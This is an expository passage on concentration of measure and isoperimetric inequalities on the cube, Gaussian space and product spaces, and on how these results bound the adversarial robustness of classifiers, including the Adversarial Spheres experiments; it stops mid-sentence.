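The same reasoning bounds the concentration function of the cube. If A has measure at least one half, the measure outside A_r is at most exp(−2r²/n). With n = 10,000, less than 0.04% of all strings are more than 200 flips away from A. *Metric embeddings of cubes into dense subsets of cubes* (2026) also derives concentration from Harper's theorem.

For large n the central limit theorem gives a more accurate formula. The number of heads is approximately Gaussian, so a ball of measure μ has a radius of about n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2. Growing from measure μ to measure μ′ therefore takes about

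√n (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2

steps. No set can require more than this, up to the error of the approximation, and balls do require it. In Gaussian space a half-space needs the distance Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ) for the same growth, so on the cube √n/2 steps correspond to one unit of Gaussian distance. A single step from a ball of measure μ adds about 2φ(Φ⁻¹(μ))/√n, which is the source of the figure 0.80/√n for half of the cube.

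The Gaussian formula requires μ and μ′ to stay fixed as n grows. Its error in the measure of a ball can be of order 1/√n, the bound used in *Randomness extraction and asymptotic Hamming distance* (2010). This error can exceed the whole measure of a very small set. Hoeffding's inequality holds even when μ and μ′ vary with n.

In *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension*, Posobin and Shen (2018) state Harper's theorem for exponentially small sets using the entropy function H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A ball of radius pn, with p at most 1/2, has about 2^(H(p)n) strings, up to a factor polynomial in n. A set of that size therefore grows to at least about 2^(H(p+τ)n) strings in τn steps, as long as p + τ is at most 1/2. For example, a set of 2^(0.5n) strings corresponds to p = 0.11, so changing 1% of the bits enlarges it to at least about 2^(0.53n) strings.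 Reaching half of the cube takes at most about 0.39n changes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker bound of 0.42n.

### Unequal probabilities and larger alphabets

Harper's theorem for the cube assumes fair, independent bits. A weaker bound holds for every product distribution, meaning the coordinates are independent but may have different distributions and take values in any alphabet.

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality. Let g be a function of n independent variables that changes by at most 1 when any one variable changes. Then g exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for falling t or more below the mean. Posobin and Shen derive this by revealing the variables one at a time. Each new value can shift the expected value of g only within a range of width 1, and these shifts average zero, so their sum satisfies the same tail bound as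 the number of heads in n coin tosses, measured from its mean.

Now take g(x) to be the distance from x to A. Changing one coordinate of x changes this distance by at most 1. Let m be its mean. The distance is zero on A, so every point of A falls below the mean by m, and McDiarmid's inequality gives

μ(A) ≤ exp(−2m²/n), and hence m ≤ √(n ln(1/μ(A))/2).

A set of substantial measure thus has a small average distance to the other points. The other half of McDiarmid's inequality shows that few points lie much farther away than the average. With t = √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2), the share of points at distance m + t or more is at most 1 − μ′. Adding the two estimates gives a sufficient radius,

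r = √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2),

the same formula as the one from Harper and Hoeffding on the cube.

Information theorists know a version of this result as the blowing-up lemma. Its first proof was rather technical and relied on an isoperimetric inequality due to Margulis, according to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012). The book proves the two-term bound by a method similar to that of later work by Marton. Multiplying the two tail estimates gives a simpler, slightly weaker form, in which the measure of A times the measure of the points at distance r or more from A is at most exp(−r²/n). *On McDiarmid's inequality for Hamming distance* (2016) presents this as an improvement on McDiarmid's original exponent, which was half as large.

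The more general result is somewhat less accurate. The table gives the number of steps, as a multiple of √n, for a set of fair bits when n is large.

| Growth in measure | True number for a ball | Harper with Hoeffding | McDiarmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 1.16 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 50% to 99% | 1.16 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 1% to 99% | 2.33 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| One in a million to 50% | 2.38 | 2.63 | 3.22 |

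McDiarmid's inequality gives its loosest bounds when a set grows from or to half of the cube. It bounds how far the distance to the set deviates from its mean, which may differ from its median, so the formula keeps a term of 0.59√n that Harper's theorem removes. It also does not show which sets grow slowest.

For biased bits, the formula's bound can be much too large. Suppose that each of 10,000 bits equals 1 with probability 0.01. The number of ones then has a standard deviation of about 10, so the set of strings with few ones grows from 1% to 99% in about 46 steps, while the formula's bound is 303. McDiarmid's inequality accounts for how much one coordinate can change the distance, but not for how rarely it does so. Talagrand's convex distance, a different way of measuring how far a point is from a set, gives stronger results for some product distributions.

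A larger alphabet does not by itself make the formula worse. If all letters are equally likely and their number is even, we can mark half of them and consider the strings with at most k marked letters. The number of marked letters has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair tosses, and one change can replace a marked letter with an unmarked one. These sets therefore grow exactly like Hamming balls on the cube. *Large tight components and Dirac thresholds for tight Hamilton cycles* (2026) uses a version of Harper's theorem for uniform strings over larger alphabets, in which the comparison sets are weighted Hamming balls and the weight reflects the fraction of the alphabet that is marked.

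### Sets that are almost optimal on the cube

Hamming balls are the only optimal sets of their sizes, but at other sizes the optimum need not be unique. For n = 3, the sets {000, 100} and {000, 110} both have neighbourhoods of 6 strings, although the first pair is at distance 1 and the second at distance 2. Räty extends this example to larger radii. The union of two overlapping balls of equal radius has the same size whether their centres are 1 or 2 apart, and its neighbourhoods are equally large in both cases at every distance. Räty also proves that a set with the smallest possible neighbourhood at distance 1 has the smallest possible neighbourhood at every greater distance.

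*Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (Keevash and Long, 2018) shows that a set whose boundary is very close to the minimum is close to a Hamming ball. Let A have as many strings as a ball of radius k, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1. If the number of strings at distance 1 from A is at most 1 + δ/(1000n) times the number for the ball, then A differs from some Hamming ball in at most δ·C(n − 1, k) strings, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n − 1. When A contains half of the cube and n = 1,001, the theorem applies only if the boundary is within about one part in a million of the minimum, and it then guarantees that A differs from a ball on at most 1.3% of all strings.

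This condition cannot be weakened, except possibly in the constant 1,000. Keevash and Long give the example of the set of n-bit strings with a majority of ones among the bits outside two fixed positions. For odd n, the set's boundary is only 1 + 1/n times the minimum, yet the set differs from every Hamming ball in at least C(n − 1, k) strings.

The proof works backwards through the compressions. It starts from the initial segment they produce and shows that, as long as the boundary stays small, undoing each compression keeps the set close to an optimal one. For sizes between those of two balls, the theorem compares A with generalised Hamming balls, which include a second kind of optimal set besides the initial segments.

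Przykucki and Roberts (2018), in *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube*, allow a much larger excess, but only for very small sets. They consider a set A of C(n, k) strings, where k is at most log n/(3 log log n). The optimal sets of this size consist mostly of strings at distance exactly k from a centre, and have about C(n, k + 1) neighbours. Suppose p is at least of order k, and pk³ is a small fraction of n. They show that if A has at most C(n, k + 1) + p·C(n, k) neighbours, then all but a constant times pk·C(n, k − 1) of its strings lie at distance k from a single string. For fixed k, the boundary can exceed the minimum by a small constant fraction, compared with a fraction of order 1/n in Keevash and Long's theorem. However, even with a million bits, the condition on k allows only k = 1.

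Neither theorem covers a set that holds a fixed share of the cube and has a boundary, say, half a percent above the minimum. Such a set can differ noticeably from a ball. For example, the set of strings with a majority of ones among a fixed 99% of the bits has a boundary about 0.5% larger than the minimum. It differs from the ball of strings with a majority of ones among all the bits on about 3% of the cube.

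## How are the two inequalities related, and how do they carry over to other distributions?

The Gaussian inequality follows from an inequality on the cube. *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube* (Bobkov, 1997) derives the Gaussian inequality from a statement about a two-point space, without using the sphere or rearranging any sets. Bobkov works with functions with values between 0 and 1 and returns to sets only at the last step.

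### From two points to Gaussian space

Let I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) be the boundary measure of a half-space of measure p. It is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. Bobkov proves that for all a and b between 0 and 1,

I((a + b)/2) ≤ ½√(I(a)² + ((a − b)/2)²) + ½√(I(b)² + ((a − b)/2)²).

For a = 0 and b = 1, the left side is 0.399 and the right side is 0.5.

In *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, O'Donnell (2014) explains why the Gaussian appears in a two-point problem by considering a small gap between a and b. If a = p + δ and b = p − δ with δ small, the right side of the inequality exceeds the left by about (δ²/2)(I″(p) + 1/I(p)). The inequality therefore requires I·I″ ≥ −1, which φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) satisfies with equality for every p. Bobkov used elementary calculus for larger gaps. Barthe and Maurey later showed that small gaps are enough, because a random walk of many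 tiny steps can replace one large jump.

The second step goes from one bit to n bits, which here take the values −1 and 1. For a function f on {−1,1}^n, the discrete gradient |∇f(x)| is the square root of a sum with one term for each bit. The term is the square of half the change in f when that bit flips. Writing E for the average over all strings, Bobkov's inequality is

I(E f) ≤ E √(I(f)² + |∇f|²).

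For n = 1 this is the two-point inequality. For the induction step, a function f on n + 1 bits splits into two functions f₀ and f₁ on n bits, according to the value of the last bit, with averages a₀ and a₁. On the first half of the cube, the quantity under the average is the length of the vector with components √(I(f₀)² + |∇f₀|²) and (f₀ − f₁)/2. The average length of a vector is at least the length of the average vector. The first component averages at least I(a₀) by the induction hypothesis, and the second averages (a₀ − a₁)/2, so the average over the first half is at least √(I(a₀)² + ((a₀ − a₁)/2)²). Similarly, the average over the second half is at least √(I(a₁)² + ((a₀ − a₁)/2)²). By the two-point inequality, the average of these two bounds is at least I((a₀ + a₁)/2), which is I(E f).

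The induction relies on the bits being independent. *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature* (2026) proves a local version for dependent bits, assuming a condition on the distribution's curvature instead.

The third step uses the central limit theorem to carry the inequality over to a smooth function f of d Gaussian coordinates. We replace each coordinate by the sum of k bits divided by √k. Flipping one bit moves its coordinate by 2/√k, so half the change in f is about 1/√k times the slope of f in that direction. Squaring this and adding over the k bits gives the squared slope. As k grows, the length of the discrete gradient approaches that of the ordinary gradient and the scaled sums become Gaussian, so the same inequality holds on Gaussian space.

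To recover the inequality for a set A, Bobkov chooses a function that equals 1 on A and falls to 0 at distance h:

f(x) = max(1 − dist(x, A)/h, 0).

The gradient of f is at most 1/h in the strip between A and A_h, and zero elsewhere. Since √(u² + v²) ≤ u + v for nonnegative u and v, the inequality gives

I(E f) ≤ E I(f) + (γ(A_h) − γ(A))/h.

As h shrinks to zero, the average of f tends to γ(A), and E I(f) tends to zero because I(f) is zero outside the strip and the strip's measure tends to zero. (If the boundary of A has positive measure, γ⁺(A) is infinite and there is nothing to prove.) This gives I(γ(A)) ≤ γ⁺(A), the boundary form of the Gaussian theorem, which implies the neighbourhood form. Latała also gives the reverse derivation, which applies the theorem for sets in d + 1 dimensions to the region where Φ(y) < f(x).

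The argument also shows that I is the largest nonnegative continuous function that satisfies the two-point inequality and vanishes at 0 and 1. Any such function J satisfies J(γ(A)) ≤ γ⁺(A), and half-spaces have γ⁺(A) = I(γ(A)), so J ≤ I.

### Hamming balls as half-spaces

If each bit is −1 or 1, a Hamming ball around the string of all −1s is the part of the cube where (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n is at most some number a. The ball is therefore a half-space restricted to the cube. For large n its measure is close to Φ(a), which is why Φ appears in both theories. Flipping r bits corresponds to moving a Gaussian distance of 2r/√n.

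Harper's theorem is nevertheless too weak to replace Bobkov's inequality in the proof. Suppose again that k bits represent each of d Gaussian coordinates. Then r flips can move a point by up to 2r/√k in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. Harper's theorem with n = dk shows that the neighbourhood within ℓ1 distance ε has measure at least Φ(a + ε/√d). It gives no better bound for Euclidean distance, and in 3,072 dimensions this guaranteed growth is about 55 times too slow. The gradient in Bobkov's inequality adds the squares of the changes, so it becomes a Euclidean length in the limit.

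On the cube, however, Bobkov's inequality is not exact for balls. If f is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, the inequality gives a lower bound of I(μ(A)) on the average of |∇f|. Bobkov calculates that for balls of measure p this average tends to √2·I(p) as the dimension grows. For sets that fill half of the cube, the lower bound is 0.399, while the average is 0.5 for a face and tends to 0.564 for a ball. The factor √2 comes from the sharp edge of the ball, and it disappears if f falls from 1 to 0 gradually over many layers, as it does in the Gaussian limit.

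Faces and smaller subcubes have no counterpart in Gaussian space. O'Donnell uses this to explain why inequalities on the cube typically imply Gaussian ones but the reverse often fails.

### Euclidean distance on the cube

On {0,1}^n, reaching most points from a set of measure one half can take on the order of √n bit flips. The Euclidean distance between two bit strings is the square root of their Hamming distance, so √n flips correspond to a Euclidean distance of n^(1/4). This distance grows with n, unlike the corresponding distance in Gaussian space.

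Let A be the set of strings with at most n/2 ones, and let x be a string with n/2 + √n/2 ones, which is one standard deviation above average. The nearest string in A is √n/2 flips away from x. The convex hull of A, the smallest convex set that contains it, consists of all points of the solid cube whose coordinates add up to at most n/2. We can reach the hull by lowering each 1 in x slightly instead of changing some of them to 0. If x has n/2 + m ones, its distance to the hull is m/√(n/2 + m).

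| n | Flips from x to A | Euclidean distance from x to A | Euclidean distance from x to the convex hull of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 22.4 | 0.71 |

The distance to the hull levels off near 0.71, so it behaves like a Gaussian distance.

### Talagrand's convex distance

Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, extended this observation to every product distribution. His convex distance starts from a weighted version of Hamming distance, in which a difference at position i costs αᵢ instead of 1. The weights are nonnegative and their squares add up to 1. For a point x and a set A,

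D(x, A) = max over α of min over y in A of (the sum of αᵢ over the positions where x and y differ).

The weights may depend on x but not on y. They are the weights that make A look as far away from x as possible. Earlier results covered one fixed list of weights at a time, whereas Talagrand's theorem covers all lists at once. In the form that Cook, in *Notes on Talagrand's inequality*, gives, the probability that a random point has D(x, A) > t is at most

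exp(−t²/4)/P(A),

with no dependence on the number of coordinates.

The convex distance gets its name from an equivalent definition. Each y in A gives a string with a 1 wherever x and y differ and a 0 elsewhere, and the convex distance is the Euclidean distance from the origin to the convex hull of these strings. According to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024), Talagrand was following advice from his thesis adviser, Gustave Choquet, that it always helps to consider the convex hull. For bit strings, replacing each y with its string of differences from x only reflects some coordinates, which leaves distances unchanged, so D(x, A) equals the Euclidean distance from x to the convex hull of A, the last column of the table. *Remarks on Talagrand's deviation inequality* proves a slightly stronger bound for distances to convex hulls, that the average of exp(D²/4) is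 at most 1/P(A).

*Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) points out that the convex distance is at least the Hamming distance divided by √n, as giving every coordinate the weight 1/√n shows. The theorem therefore implies concentration in Hamming distance, but with the exponent r²/(4n) instead of the r²/n that McDiarmid's inequality gives. The theorem gives a stronger bound than McDiarmid's inequality when a few coordinates matter much more than the rest.

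In the earlier example of 10,000 bits that each equal 1 with probability 0.01, the set of strings with at most k ones, where k is about 77, grew from 1% to 99% in about 46 steps. Talagrand's theorem gives an upper bound of about 75 steps, compared with McDiarmid's 303. To derive it, suppose x has m ones, with m > k, and each position where x has a 1 gets weight 1/√m, while the others get none. Every string in the set differs from x in at least m − k of the weighted positions, so the convex distance from x to the set is at least (m − k)/√m, and applying the theorem to this distance gives the bound.

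The theorem also applies to functions. If F is convex and 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, and the coordinates of its input are independent and lie in [0,1], then F differs from its median by t or more with probability at most 4 exp(−t²/4). Cook uses this for the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix. According to *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019), the original motivation was the length of a sum of fixed vectors with random signs. The bound can fail if F is not convex. For example, the Euclidean distance to the set of strings with at most n/2 ones is 1-Lipschitz but not convex, and it is zero on at least half of the cube but of order n^(1/4) on much of the rest.

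A point can have a small convex distance to a set and still be far from it in Euclidean distance, because the nearest point of the set's convex hull may lie outside the set. An input near the convex hull of an error region can therefore be far from every error.

### Distributions that are images of a Gaussian

Some distributions inherit the Gaussian inequality for Euclidean distance directly. Let T be a map from Gaussian space to another space with Lipschitz constant L, so that T(x) and T(y) are never more than L times as far apart as x and y. If z is a standard Gaussian vector, let ν be the distribution of T(z). Then

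if ν(B) = Φ(a), then ν(B_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε/L) for every ε > 0.

For the proof, let A be the set of points that T sends into B. By the definition of ν, γ(A) = ν(B) = Φ(a). If z lies within ε/L of a point of A, then T(z) lies within ε of a point of B. So T sends the whole ε/L-neighbourhood of A into B_ε, and the Gaussian theorem gives

ν(B_ε) ≥ γ(A_(ε/L)) ≥ Φ(a + ε/L).

The target space may have any dimension, so T can be, for instance, a network that generates images from Gaussian noise. No such T can produce the uniform distribution on {0,1}^n, because a continuous map cannot split Gaussian space into separate points.

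The solid cube [0,1]^d with its uniform distribution does have such a map. Apply Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector. Each Φ(zᵢ) is uniform on [0,1], since the probability that Φ(zᵢ) is at most p is the probability that zᵢ is at most Φ⁻¹(p), which is p. The slope of Φ is φ, whose largest value is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. This is the Lipschitz constant of the map, so a set of volume Φ(a) in the solid cube satisfies

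volume of A_ε ≥ Φ(a + √(2π) ε).

Shafahi and colleagues prove the same bound. In every dimension, if a set fills 1% of the solid cube, then at least half of the cube is therefore within a distance of 0.93 of the set, and at least 99% is within 1.86. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points of the cube are typically about 22.6 apart.

Unlike the Gaussian theorem, this bound has no single family of slowest-growing sets. Shafahi and colleagues note that the slowest-growing shape, if there is one, depends on both the volume and ε. For example, we can halve a high-dimensional cube by requiring either the first coordinate or the average of all coordinates to be at most 1/2. At ε = 0.1, the half defined by the first coordinate grows to 60% of the cube, and the half defined by the average grows to 63.5%. At ε = 0.5, the first fills the cube, while the second reaches only about 96%. The formula's lower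 bounds at these two values of ε are 59.9% and 89.5%.

Caffarelli's contraction theorem supplies a map for a large class of densities. A density exp(−W) is α-strongly log-concave if W curves upwards at a rate of at least α in every direction, meaning that all its second derivatives along straight lines are at least α. The theorem concerns the optimal transport map, which turns the standard Gaussian into the target distribution while moving points by the smallest possible average squared distance. As *An entropic generalization of Caffarelli's contraction theorem via covariance inequalities* (2022) states it, this map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/√α. Hence

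ν(B_ε) ≥ Φ(a + √α ε) whenever ν(B) = Φ(a).

A Gaussian whose standard deviation is 2 in its widest direction and smaller in the others has α = 1/4. If a set has probability Φ(a) under this Gaussian, its ε-neighbourhood has probability at least Φ(a + ε/2). Half-spaces whose boundary is perpendicular to the widest direction attain this bound.

Kim and Milman (2010), in *A Generalization of Caffarelli's Contraction Theorem via (reverse) Heat Flow*, construct a contraction differently. They use a diffusion process to turn the target gradually into a Gaussian, then reverse the flow. This recovers Caffarelli's bound and extends it to some other pairs of distributions.

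The condition on α excludes many distributions, including any with two separate peaks. One example is an equal mixture of two Gaussians on a line, centred at −10 and 10, each with standard deviation 1. The half-line below 0 has measure one half, but widening it by 5 adds less than one part in a million, so any map from a Gaussian to this distribution must have an enormous Lipschitz constant. There may also be no single L for the whole space if the curvature of W fades far from the centre. For that case, *Bounds on optimal transport maps onto log-concave measures* (Colombo and Fathi, 2019) shows that the map is still Lipschitz on bounded regions and limits how fast its stretching grows. *Caffarelli Estimates under Lipschitz Perturbations* (2026) studies whether bounds independent of the dimension survive changes to the density with limited slope but no limit on curvature.

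## How does a theorem about sets become a limit on every classifier?

An isoperimetric inequality becomes a limit on classifiers once we decide which set an attacker is trying to reach. Researchers have chosen this set in three ways, and the choice affects both the size of the limits and their meaning.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

Let f be the classifier, c the ground truth, x the original input and x′ the perturbed one. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish the definitions by which label f(x′) must differ from.

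| Definition | x′ is a successful attack if | Set that the attacker tries to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | All inputs that f gets wrong |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | From an input that f labels k, all inputs that f labels differently |
| Corrupted input | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | From an input whose true label is k, all inputs that f does not label k |

The prediction-change and corrupted-input definitions agree at every x that f labels correctly, because f(x) = c(x) there. The corrupted-input and error-region definitions agree whenever the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, so that c(x′) = c(x). Both conditions usually hold when an accurate classifier is applied to photographs with barely visible changes, but they can fail for other inputs.

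Diochnos and colleagues demonstrate this with monotone conjunctions, rules that label a bit string positive exactly when certain bits are all 1. They trained the FIND-S algorithm on 7,232 random strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts with the rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1. For each string whose correct label is positive, it drops from the rule every bit that is 0 in that string.

If the true rule requires 20 bits, the correct answer is yes for only about one random string in a million. The training set almost never contains such a string, so the learned rule still requires all 100 bits. A random string has about 50 zeros, so an attacker must flip about 50 bits to change the learned rule's output from no to yes. The rule's robustness is therefore about 50 by the prediction-change and corrupted-input definitions. But flipping only about 10 bits sets all 20 relevant bits to 1, which makes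 the correct answer yes while the learned rule still outputs no. By the error-region definition, the robustness is therefore only about 10.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. When the true rule required 8 bits or fewer, FIND-S always learned it exactly, so there were no errors for an attacker to find. But about 4 flips change the answer for an 8-bit rule, and the other two definitions count this as a successful attack even though the new answer is correct. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier is wrong at x′.

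### The general theorem

Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition in their theorem about concentrated spaces. Recall that a set of measure at least one half has a b-neighbourhood of measure at least 1 − α(b), where α is the concentration function. For a classifier with error region E,

if μ(E) > α(b₁), then μ(E_(b₁+b₂)) ≥ 1 − α(b₂).

The first step is to show that the b₁-neighbourhood of E fills more than half of the space. Suppose it does not. Then the set S of points farther than b₁ from E has measure at least one half, so its b₁-neighbourhood has measure at least 1 − α(b₁), which is greater than 1 − μ(E). Two sets whose measures add up to more than 1 must overlap, so some point of E lies within b₁ of a point of S, which contradicts the definition of S.

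Since E_(b₁) has measure above one half, all but at most α(b₂) of the space lies within b₂ of E_(b₁) by the definition of α, and therefore within b₁ + b₂ of E.

On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues puts α below 1% at about 5.2 degrees. If a classifier errs on slightly more than 1% of this sphere, then 99% of inputs lie within about 10.4 degrees of an error. The exact isoperimetric inequality gives about 8.5 degrees, so the bound from the more general argument is about a fifth looser here.

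In return, the theorem also covers many spaces whose slowest-growing sets are unknown. The examples Mahloujifar and colleagues list include the rotations of n-dimensional space and the orderings of n items, where the distance between two orderings is the number of positions in which they differ. A program that classifies random rankings is therefore subject to the same kind of limit as one that classifies points on a sphere.

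### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors, but a very small error rate is enough. On the same sphere, if a classifier errs on one input in a billion, half of all inputs still lie within about 11.5 degrees of an error. If it makes no errors, E is empty, so its neighbourhoods are empty too and the adversarial risk is zero at every distance. A perfect score on a test set does not show that E is empty, because E may be so small that the test set contains no inputs from it.

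The inputs must also come from a concentrated distribution, which excludes data whose classes lie far apart. If two classes each contain half of the inputs and every point of one is more than D away from the other, then the D-neighbourhood of either class contains no inputs from the other. So α(b) is at least one half for every b up to D, and at those distances the theorem applies only to classifiers that are wrong more than half the time.

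The result is alarming only if small changes also preserve meaning, so that x′ still belongs to the class of x. The theorem does not guarantee this. Suppose that inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution and that the true label depends on whether the first coordinate is positive. A classifier that places the threshold at 0.025 instead of 0 errs on the 1% of inputs between the two values. From an input with first coordinate 1, an attacker can move down to 0.02, where the classifier wrongly changes its label. From −1, the attacker can move up to 0.02, where the true label has changed but the classifier's has not. The error-region definition counts both moves as successful, but only the move from 1 resembles the familiar case of a network labelling an ox "traffic light". Diochnos and colleagues also describe a stricter definition, which requires f(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′)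 and so excludes the move from −1.

On a concentrated space, such changes of true class are unavoidable. In a version of their theorem for prediction changes, Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that unless f gives one label to almost all inputs, most inputs lie close to an input that f labels differently. Their proof divides the labels into two groups, each covering a substantial share of the space. The neighbourhood of each group covers almost the whole space, so most inputs are close to both groups. This result also applies to a perfect classifier, whose label changes only where the true label changes. On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, if two true classes each fill half of the surface, at least 98% of inputs lie within about 5.2 degrees of the other class.

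The assumptions about concentration and meaning therefore conflict when we apply them to all classes together. If a small change never turns a cat into a dog, the distribution of all cat and dog pictures is not concentrated at that distance. The argument can still work within a single class.

### One class at a time

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proves a limit that assumes concentration only within each class. The assumption takes the form of a transportation-cost inequality. Let μ now be the distribution of inputs in class k, and let W(ν, μ) be the root-mean-square distance that probability must travel to turn another distribution ν into μ by the cheapest route. The relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) measures how different the two distributions are without regard to distance. The assumption is that, for some constant σ and every ν,

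W(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

Marton's version of the blowing-up lemma turns this into a statement about neighbourhoods. Let B be the set of inputs that f does not label k, and let p = μ(B), the error rate on the class. Let R be the set of inputs in the class that lie farther than ε from B, and let q = μ(R). If we restrict μ to B, its relative entropy to μ is ln(1/p). If we restrict it to R, the relative entropy is ln(1/q). By the assumption, we can move the probability from B to the whole class and then from the whole class to R at a total cost of at most

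σ√(2 ln(1/p)) + σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

But every point of R is farther than ε from B, so the cost is also at least ε. Solving for q gives

q ≤ exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)) for ε ≥ ε₀, where ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/p)).

Here q is the share of the class on which no perturbation of size ε can succeed. The average distance from an input in the class to B is at most ε₀ + σ√(π/2). With an error rate of 1%, ε₀ is about 3.03σ, so the average distance is at most about 4.29σ.

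Dohmatob calls σ the natural noise level of the class. For a Gaussian class it is the largest standard deviation in any direction, and for a sphere of radius r in d dimensions it is r/√(d − 1). If a map with Lipschitz constant L generates the class from standard Gaussian noise, σ is at most L. Multiplying the density by a factor that varies by at most 2 can no more than double σ. A class of several distant clusters either has a very large σ or violates the assumption.

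The argument uses the corrupted-input definition because it compares f(x′) with the true label of x. Dohmatob's main theorem measures distance along the set of possible inputs in class k, so the attacker's x′ stays in that set. If the classes do not overlap, x′ still belongs to class k, and the objection that the true class may have changed does not apply. If the classes overlap, as two Gaussian classes always do, x′ may be more typical of the other class.

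One of Dohmatob's corollaries cannot be correct as stated. It concerns ℓ∞ perturbations, which change each coordinate by up to ε, and divides the critical distance by √d. For a standard Gaussian class with 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, it implies that almost no input stays correctly classified under changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate. But if the errors are the inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33, only changes to that coordinate matter, and 98.7% of inputs stay correctly classified. The main theorem does not depend on this corollary.

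### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested a limit of this kind on trained networks. Each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere it lies on. The classes are perfectly separable, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes, and a threshold on the input's distance from the origin is enough to separate them.

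Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new test points. They searched for errors by changing an input in small steps that increased the network's loss, rescaling it after each step to its original length. The changed input therefore stayed on the same sphere as the original and kept its true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

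The spherical inequality explains why errors this rare can be so close. The average distance to an error is greatest when the errors form a cap, and for large d it is then about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√d.

With d = 500, this is 0.104 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Dohmatob's more general bound gives 0.19 at 1%, nearly twice the exact value. The network with an average distance of 0.18 made no errors in the test, so its true error rate is unknown, and this result alone does not show how close it came to the limit.

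Gilmer and colleagues therefore compared 60 networks at stages of training when errors were still frequent enough to count. The networks had three designs, ranging from one with a single hidden layer to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. For each network, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the average distance to an error from 100 starting points. The distances were close to the spherical limit for all three designs. However, the attack used to measure distance does not always find the nearest error, so the measured distances may be too large and the networks somewhat farther below the limit than they appear.

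The simplest design also shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still easy to attack. This network squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid of the form Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the αᵢ are coefficients that depend on the learned weights. The network classifies every input correctly exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.69 and 1. After training on a million examples, more than half of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was at most 10⁻¹¹. In a random input, each zᵢ² is a small share of the total, so coefficients that are too large and too small average out. An attacker can shift the input towards directions whose coefficients are all too large or all too small.

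When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same design on 50 million points, all the coefficients ended in the correct range, and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. Robustness was therefore possible on this task, but the limit meant that it required an extremely low error rate. Robustness also depends on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres from a graph that joins nearby points. It notes that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fails on the outer sphere, because a point there is typically 1.84 from another random point on the same sphere but only 1.64 from a point on the inner sphere.

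The match between networks and the limit does not hold for handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the digit images and whose average distance from the images was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. No limit that depends only on the error rate could explain such a short distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the spherical result as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robust image classification is impossible.

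### Small perturbations and the decision boundary

For very small perturbations, the boundary measure of the error region determines the added risk. By the definition of boundary measure,

μ(E_ε) ≈ μ(E) + ε · μ⁺(E) when ε is small.

For Gaussian inputs and an error rate of 1%, μ⁺(E) is at least 0.027, so a perturbation of size 0.1 adds at least about 0.27 percentage points to the risk. If the errors form a thin slab through the origin, the same perturbation adds about 8 points. This linear approximation becomes poor at larger distances because the boundary grows as the neighbourhood spreads. For a half-space at ε = 1, it gives a total risk of 3.7%, while the true value is 9.2%.

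The same reasoning applies to prediction changes, with the decision boundary in place of the edge of the error region. If f gives each of two labels to half of Gaussian space, at least a share 2Φ(ε) − 1 of inputs lies within ε of the decision boundary, even if f makes no errors. This follows from applying the isoperimetric inequality to both halves. For small ε, this lower bound is about 0.8ε.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, connect this share to error rates when the true label is partly random. Let B_ε be the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input within ε. Let R₀ be the amount by which the ordinary error rate of f exceeds the lowest possible one, and let R_ε be the amount by which its error rate under attack exceeds that same minimum. For every classifier and every distribution,

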